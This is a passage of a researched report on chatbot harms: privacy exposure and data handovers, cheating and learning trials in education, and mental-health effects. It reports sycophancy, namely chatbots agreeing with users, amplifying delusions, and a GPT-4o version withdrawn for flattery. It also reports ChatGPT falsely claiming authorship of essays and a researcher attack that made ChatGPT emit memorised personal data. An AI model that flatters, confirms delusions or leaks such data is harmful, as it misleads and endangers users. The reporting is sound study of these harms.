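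That was too confident. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters from the Times soon identified one user from her searches. A chat can reveal more than a search. The danger here is much smaller, because AOL let anyone see its data and grouped each person's searches together, while the court limited access to a few people bound by confidentiality. There is no public evidence that the handover has harmed any user.

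In July 2026 the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI's duties to its users and to the court are in tension because deleting old chats usually protects users but can destroy evidence during a lawsuit. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that at the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether to decide the main copyright questions without a trial.

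Courts can only order a company to hand over data it has, and some critics fault OpenAI for collecting so much. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with".

### Police and prosecutors

Investigators can get chats from the chatbot company with a warrant or from a suspect's own devices. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Their evidence included an image of a burning city he had asked ChatGPT to make, and his question to it about whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. The same month, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The prompts were harmless, but the user had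 mentioned them to an undercover agent investigating child abuse websites.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of fraud, had created with Claude while working on his defence. The FBI had seized the documents. Rakoff reasoned that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. The ruling affects people who use a chatbot to prepare for a meeting with their lawyer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection of those with a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

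Whether police use of chatbot records is harmful depends on the case. Most people would want the police to be able to find an arsonist, but a record of someone's questions could also make an innocent person look guilty. People who know this may stop asking questions they have good reason to ask.

### Training, memory and advertising

Companies also reuse people's chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that all six appeared to use chats for training by default. Anthropic changed its policy in autumn 2025, when it began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't opt out.

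Memory is a second form of reuse. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations when answering a new question. This can make it more useful and safer. For example, it is less likely to suggest ibuprofen to someone who has previously mentioned taking a blood thinner. But someone who borrows an unlocked phone could also ask the chatbot for personal details from the owner's past conversations.

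Advertising gives companies a reason to learn more about users than they need to answer a question. In December 2025 Meta began using conversations with its chatbot to choose which advertisements people see. Users could opt out only by not using the chatbot. Meta excluded subjects such as health, religion and politics, and did not initially apply the policy in the EU or the UK. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and promised not to show advertisers anyone's chats. But if an advertisement appears only to people who discuss debt, the advertiser can still infer that anyone who clicks on it has discussed debt.

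This is close to the exploitation of what users confide that Weidinger and colleagues anticipated. There is little evidence so far on whether it has harmed anyone.

### Leaks from training text

Developers' original worry was well founded in that models do memorise some of their training text. Weidinger and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that at least 0.1% of the samples they drew from GPT-2 were copied word for word from its training text, and some of these contained personal details. Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages in all. Larger models memorise more, and models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

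ChatGPT had the same weakness, although its safety training partly hid it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a simple instruction that made it abandon its usual behaviour and output memorised text. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They told OpenAI before publishing.

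The clearest case of harm comes from Lee Luda, a narrower chatbot that the South Korean company ScatterLab released in December 2020. It disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training text. Users sued, and a regulator fined the company. The training text came from private messages that people had uploaded to another ScatterLab app for relationship advice, not from public web pages. The case supports developers' fears about training data and shows why it matters whether developers train on users' chats.

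No comparable case involving ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is well documented. Much of what researchers extracted was already on the public web, where it is easier to find with a search engine. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* also describes leaving websites that collect personal data out of training data and removing duplicates, which should reduce memorisation. However, when a chatbot gives a stranger someone's phone number, the number's owner will rarely learn where the stranger got it, so the absence of known victims is fairly weak evidence that there are none.

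Correct guesses about people may be a greater danger, because filtering can't prevent them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave models Reddit comments and asked them to infer traits such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. This shows that a stalker or a government could infer these traits, but not how often anyone does.

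### What regulators did

Italy was the first country to act, when its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data ten days after the March 2023 bug. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored access about a month later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training.

In November 2024 the Garante decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. It alleged that OpenAI had not reported the March breach to the regulator, had no legal basis for training on personal data, had told people too little about that training and had no system to verify ages. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes.

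A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that under EU rules, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary four days after the breach, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator, as other national regulators had done. The allegations remain open, and the Irish regulator may take them up.

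Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The subtitle's count leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante also imposed in 2025 on the maker of the companion chatbot Replika. For the breach that started the Italian case, the only fine known to stand is from South Korea. The South Korean regulator found that the bug had exposed the details of 687 people in the country and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for reporting it late.

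### Harm after exposure

Exposed records are much easier to count than the people who suffered because of them. No fraud is publicly known to have followed the March 2023 bug, and the last four digits of a card number are not enough to spend someone's money. The shared chats were more dangerous, because some contained names alongside medical or legal problems, and copies can survive after a company removes the original page. Reporters described embarrassing chats they found, but seldom traced what happened to the people afterwards.

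Privacy made up a small share of the Reddit complaints and of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison, but both counts probably understate the harm. A blackmail victim may keep quiet, and a rejected job applicant won't know that the employer found their chat about depression. The best-documented consequences have been for criminal suspects, because prosecutors have to present their evidence in court.

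The worst case would be a large-scale theft of chat histories, and every conversation a company keeps adds to what could be stolen. In November 2025 OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would stop even its own staff from reading users' messages. It also planned to keep automated checks for threats to life and serious misuse, with a small team reviewing the most serious cases. Those reviewers will need some way to read chats, which a court or a thief may also try to use.

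## What has chatbot use done to education?

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Developers had published almost nothing that would have prepared either district. In 2020, OpenAI included a four-word phrase about fraudulent essays in its list of possible misuses of GPT-3, and in 2021, DeepMind's researchers wrote one sentence about exam cheating. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, after both bans, OpenAI warned that people who depend on a model might lose skills or never develop them.

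Cheating is one of several harms that chatbot use has done to education. Teachers have wrongly accused students of cheating, students who rely on a chatbot may learn less even if they break no rules, and schools have had to spend time and money replacing assignments that no longer show what a student can do.

### What OpenAI told teachers

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned of wrong answers and biased behaviour but did not mention schools. In January 2023, after New York's ban, the company said it was developing ways to help people identify ChatGPT's text. That month, Sam Altman compared ChatGPT to the pocket calculator, which schools had adapted to, and said a determined person would get around any detector. A guide for educators from the same period acknowledged that many students had already used such tools for assignments without saying so.

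On 31 January OpenAI released its own detector. By the company's figures, it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly labelled 9% of human writing as AI-written. OpenAI advised against using it as the main evidence for a decision, and withdrew it in July because it was too inaccurate. In a new guide for teachers at the end of August, OpenAI answered the question of whether detectors work with "In short, no". This advice was sensible for the time, but it came after a whole school year.

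OpenAI also withheld a more promising method, watermarking, which nudges a model's choice of words into a pattern that software can recognise later. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough text, and that staff had argued for about two years over whether to release it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't. OpenAI was also concerned that students could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that watermarking could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language.

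No developer is known to have published a test of a general-purpose chatbot's effect on learning before releasing it. OpenAI did test GPT-4 on exams, including the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take for university credit. It reported that the model got the top score of five in biology, statistics and American history, but only two on both English exams. OpenAI presented these results as evidence of the model's ability, but a teacher could also have used them to identify homework that students could now get the model to do.

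### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Survey results differ on whether students now cheat more. *Cheating in the Age of Generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of American high-school students from before and after ChatGPT's release. For years, 60–70% had admitted to cheating in some way in the previous month, and in 2023 the share was about the same or slightly lower. In Britain, by contrast, the Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

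These results are compatible because the surveys counted different things. The American survey counted students who had done anything on a list that included copying a classmate's homework. Someone who used to copy from a friend and now copies from ChatGPT counts once in each year, and so does someone who went from cheating once a month to every day. The British survey counted everyone who had used AI on assessed work, including those who only asked it to explain a concept, which many universities allow. Only 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work.

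The American survey also came early. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. A survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, found that 54% of middle and high school students used AI for school in 2025. RAND asked about more than ChatGPT, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's. Still, student use has grown enough since 2023 that a flat rate of cheating that year is weak evidence about what students do now.

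Universities' disciplinary records show far lower numbers. The Guardian collected figures from British universities showing 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Proven cases of ordinary plagiarism had fallen from 19 per 1,000 in 2019–20 to about 15, which suggests that some students had switched methods.

These are only the students who were caught. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented students. Markers missed 94% of the submissions and gave them grades about half a degree class higher than those of real students. If all universities caught only 6% of such work, 5.1 proven cases per 1,000 students would mean that about 85 per 1,000 had cheated. This estimate is very rough, because Reading's markers didn't have to prove cheating and other universities may be better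 or worse at spotting it, but it is closer to what students report about themselves.

So AI cheating is common, and some of it has replaced older kinds. How much is additional is still unclear.

### False accusations

An innocent student has no obvious way to refute an AI detector's score. The detector provides no other evidence, whereas a teacher can show the book that a student copied from.

Many early detectors of AI-written text measured how predictable each word was, because language models favour likely words. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they cleared nearly all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders.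 When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the foreign students' essays with a richer vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

The best detectors are now much more accurate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial products and an open-source one on almost 2,000 human passages and AI-written versions of them. The most accurate, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages, while the open-source detector wrongly flagged about 30% or more of the human passages. GPTZero, another commercial product, also did well, but it missed around half of the AI text after the researchers ran that text through a program designed to disguise it. The human passages included news articles, reviews and extracts from novels. Essays by first-year students may be harder to classify, as may essays that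 students wrote and then had a chatbot polish.

Even a low error rate can affect many students. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of papers, but Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so a 1% rate would have meant about 750 false flags. At that rate, a student who hands in 30 honest essays during a degree has about a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if errors are random. At a tenth of the rate, the chance is 3%. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same students because of how they write.

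Some accusations of cheating are based on weaker evidence than an AI detector's result. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT can't recognise its own work, but it answered yes, and the instructor withheld grades from students who were about to graduate. The university said none of them failed the course as a result.

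Staff at the Australian Catholic University referred nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which involved AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating, according to Australia's ABC. Some students waited months for an answer while they were applying for jobs. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, but it shows that the university lacked the evidence to justify what it had put the student through. The university dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

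### What the trials found

Students who use chatbots can follow every rule and still learn less. To measure this, researchers have to compare students who had a chatbot with similar students who didn't, preferably on an exam where nobody can use AI.

The best-known trial is the mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It took place in Turkey during the 2023–24 school year. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) describes four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the curriculum according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. After a teacher's lesson, students practised problems and then sat an exam without help. One group practised with only textbooks and notes, a second with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third with a guarded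 tutor, which was GPT-4 with teachers' input and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the guarded tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as the textbook group, so even a 127% gain in practice led to no clear gain in what students could do alone. (All these percentages are relative to the textbook group's average.)

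Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Some of the damage may also have come from the chatbot's mistakes, since it got only about half the problems right. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but that could also tempt students to rely on it more.

Three trials published in 2026 gave very different results. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

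Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that asks students questions instead of simply answering theirs. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes and ran from October to December 2025, after Google had released the feature. Teachers in half the classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons. They introduced the topic, put students in pairs with a shared device, and led a discussion afterwards. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Google hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

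In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied students who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Students in some grades used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of them tried Khanmigo, the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

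Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that drew on course materials. When instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections that offered the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, though this difference could more easily be due to chance. Participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

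### Why the results differ

The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. If the whole drop came from the students who used it, and the same share used it in the same-course sections, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Asking a chatbot a few questions is very unlikely to lower grades that much.

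The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. But with only 30 instructors, the groups may have differed by chance, and grades also depend on how each instructor marks. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, told Palmer that there were no "clear findings" (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The university has delayed a wider release.

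The other trials differ partly in what they compared the AI with and in who decided when to use it:

| Trial | Who decided when to use the AI | What the comparison group had | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Students, during practice | Textbooks and notes | Exam scores down 17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Students, during practice | Textbooks and notes | About the same exam scores |
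| Google, Sierra Leone | Teachers | Ordinary lessons | Up 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Mostly students | Small-group teaching and other software | Up 0.06–0.08 |
| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Students | The same or similar courses without the assistant | Grades down 0.29–0.37 |

In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and 69% of students used it for at least the 12 hours requested. Qualified teachers are also scarce there, so an extra source of explanations may be more useful than in Tennessee. The comparison group in Tennessee already had small-group teaching and often its own software. The Sierra Leone trial didn't measure Gemini's effect separately from that of the lesson plan, the paired work or the novelty of the devices.

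When students have to seek help themselves, most don't. LA School Report cites another tutoring program that students used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". Educational software had this problem long before chatbots. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains that researchers call it the "five-percent problem" because roughly five percent of students use such programs as intended.

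What students use AI for also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Since students chose how to use it, these two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the topic.

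Other university trials also had mixed results. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a course on mathematical proofs, students with earlier access to AI scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the others. On a midterm without AI, they averaged 69.95 and the others 71.52, a difference that could easily be chance. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with AI designed by instructors.

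### What happens without a researcher in the room

Most students use chatbots like ChatGPT at home, with a deadline and no instructions, rather than in a trial. The best evidence on this unsupervised use comes from ALEKS, an adaptive mathematics platform. Some of its practice problems are plain text, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used this difference to look for chatbot use that students had not reported.

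After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems relative to the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where using AI would have been difficult. Something other than chatbots could have caused these changes, but it would have had to begin at about the same time and affect one kind of problem and not the other. Four of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The company has an interest in showing that students should do their own practice, although a finding that they learn less from its product is not good publicity.

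Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the research on AI in education in November 2026. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Using AI to understand new material looked better for learning than using it to produce work, but neither helped consistently. Students often enjoyed learning with AI even when they learned no more, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how much they learn. None of the studies showed whether gains last over the long term. The collection is mainly preprints, and a language model did the first round of screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.

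The evidence came late. The previous edition of the review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), covered papers up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and found no high-quality causal study of students in American schools. OpenAI already knew that students were using ChatGPT before it released GPT-4, and it could have run something like the Turkish experiment then, since that took four sessions and an exam. Google has since tested tutoring models in schools. In a British trial with 165 students, human tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors approved the vast majority unedited, but adds that measuring longer-term effects would need a different kind of study.

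### Lost skills outside school

Adults may also lose skills or fail to gain them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster at the task. The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it didn't measure effects over a career.

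A study in Poland examined whether doctors lost a skill they already had after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28% to 22%. The AI was not a chatbot. The study was also not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

The study that received the most attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), measured electrical activity in the brains of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions than those using a search engine or no tool, and most could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which ChatGPT users had to write without it. The study found that people's brains do less while a machine does the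 writing. Some news reports wrongly took this as proof that ChatGPT damages the brain. Finding out whether people become worse at writing would take a longer and larger study.

### The cost of new assessments

Many universities have responded by returning to supervised exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets American students write exams in, had risen over two years by more than 30% at Texas A&M University and by 80% at the University of California, Berkeley. Supervised exams require rooms, supervisors and staff time, and they replace long essays and projects, which taught students things that a two-hour exam can't.

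Oral exams are another option. A lecturer who gives 200 students 15 minutes each needs 50 hours. That may be no more than marking their essays would take, but the lecturer can't do it at home in the evening. A professor at New York University used an AI voice agent to examine 36 students for about $15 in total, or roughly 40 cents each, excluding the staff time needed to set up the exam. Some students found the exam stressful.

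Some of the changes may be worth having anyway. *What's Old Is New* (2026) reports that students in a university course learned more from small-group tutorials than from ordinary homework. But tutorials need more teachers, which is the main reason most universities don't rely on them. There is no good estimate of the total cost, which schools have borne themselves while developers have earned subscription fees from some of their students.

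### Bans, reversals and new bans

The first bans were short. In May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, said the city would embrace ChatGPT's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was considering a more permissive policy. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched its own AI platform for students, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

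Both districts reversed their policies again in September 2026. New York paused student use of generative AI through eighth grade (roughly age 13 or 14) for one year, which affects about 600,000 children. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reports exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. High-school students may use AI in limited ways, for subjects such as "AI literacy". According to *No AI until high school* (Taitt), teachers may still use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but may not use AI to grade work or counsel students in crisis. Parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, days before term began, it was still unclear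 which tools the ban covered.

Los Angeles blocked all generative AI tools on students' school laptops and tablets. The decision surprised parents and even the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found experts and students divided.

A block on school devices can stop teachers from using guided tools in class, the use with the better results so far, but students can still use ChatGPT on their phones at home, where much of the cheating presumably takes place. New York's ban covers AI tutors as well as ordinary chatbots, so it would rule out both the tool that lowered exam scores in Turkey and the one that didn't. The case for a pause is that there is little evidence about young children either way. By the end of June 2026, Walker and colleagues had found only five strong studies of student AI use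 in American schools.

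## Can chatbots harm users' mental health?

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Less than a year later the company faced about two dozen lawsuits over deaths and damage to users' mental health. The plaintiffs describe three problems that often occur together but develop in different ways: some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, some have delusions that the chatbot supports, and some tell it they are thinking of suicide and get replies that make matters worse. Researchers have run randomised trials on loneliness and dependence, but the most serious claims are harder to check because the evidence on delusions comes mostly from medical records and the evidence on suicide mostly from test conversations and court papers.

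### How the harm might come about

Chatbots can displace human contact. A chatbot is available at any hour, writes warmly in the first person, and never gets bored or brings up troubles of its own. If it has memory, it can ask how yesterday's interview went. A lonely person may find it easier to open the app than to ring a friend, and a friend who never gets a call may stop calling too. Practical questions can also displace contact, since someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap no longer needs to ask a neighbour.

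To explain delusions, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucination. A model predicts its next reply from the whole conversation so far. If a user believes his neighbours are spying on him and the chatbot has already agreed twice, a third agreement fits the conversation well, whereas most friends would at some point object or tire of the subject. The chatbot can also hallucinate evidence for the belief, and memory can carry the belief into later chats. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar proposal by Augustin and colleagues, who call the process an "amplification spiral". In their account, the chatbot not only fails to correct a delusion but also helps the user elaborate it.

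Part of the difficulty in protecting suicidal users is recognizing them. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous information and to suggest a helpline when someone mentions suicide, which works best when a single message makes the danger plain. But a user may reveal it over weeks, in remarks that each sound like ordinary sadness, and a chatbot trained to be supportive may validate hopelessness as readily as it would annoyance with a boss. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

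### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these numbers:

- 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 1.2 million people.
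- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people.
- 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or 1.2 million people.

The groups overlap, so the estimates for each can't be added. Detecting such rare conversations is also error-prone (see the section on how harms are found). OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially.

The figures measure distress among users, and they would look much the same if ChatGPT had harmed none of these people or had helped most of them. The software counts what users write, which doesn't show how they would have fared without a chatbot.

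Some people would be in distress whether or not they used chatbots. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan at some point in 2023. If each of them had been planning for a single week, about 0.03% of adults would have been doing so in any given week. If they had all been planning throughout the year, it would have been 1.4%. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, and would match the survey if planning lasted about five and a half weeks on average. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less distressed than other people. It is also inexact because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and many people would never mention such thoughts to a chatbot.

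The comparison for psychosis is even rougher. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be about 2.7 million of 800 million people. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is well below that, and counting bipolar disorder would widen the gap, but most people with these illnesses are not in an emergency in any particular week.

Suicides among users call for the same care, because many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT recently even if it has no effect on anyone. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, which would be about 1,400 a week among 800 million people. To blame the chatbot for a particular death, we would need to know what it wrote and a good deal about the person's life.

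### Trials of dependence and loneliness

In the best-known trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. OpenAI says the aim was to find out how particular features and types of use affect loneliness, contact with other people and dependence.

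People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started. But nobody was told to use it for longer than anyone else, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to it more. The researchers randomly assigned only the topic and whether people used text or one of two voices, and these had small effects. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

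The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. It also didn't include very heavy use. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. One of the lawsuits described below alleges hundreds of hours of conversation over several months.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants. One group stopped for two weeks and the other for a single day, with software blocking more than 30 AI products. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also saw more people in person and felt better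 supported. Their working hours, mood and wider well-being did not change measurably.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Participants knew how long they had gone without AI and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain some of the effect. Still, this is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people somewhat lonelier.

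More than four-fifths of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected were about relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. The effect was larger for people who had had accounts longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT. OpenAI had warned in its GPT-4o system card about users who form a bond with the chatbot. People who lose touch with others because they no longer need to ask favours are a different and probably much larger group.

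Studies of people who do form such bonds are less conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice over about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. People who used the app intensively at first were more likely to treat it as a companion later, but early companionship did not predict heavier use. This suggests that some people come to treat the app as a companion through using it, without having sought one. But the researchers could not assign anyone to have a companion, so other differences between users may explain part of the result.

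When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the reaction showed how attached some users had become to the old model. So many users objected, some of them describing the loss of a friend, that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### How agreement changes people's judgement

Agreeable answers can affect people who are not ill or especially lonely. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Participants whose model took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes this as a reduction in "prosocial intentions". These participants also rated the model more highly and trusted it more, which helps explain why training on human ratings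 encourages sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people too much (a later section explains how it passed the company's checks).

A longer experiment suggests that the effect can extend to how people feel about each other. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, each about a personal matter they wanted advice on. The paper reports that the sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

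People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

Agreement shifted people's judgement about a quarrel even though they presumably had a fairly normal understanding of the facts, which makes part of the proposed mechanism more plausible. But none of this shows that a sycophantic chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

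### Delusions in medical records

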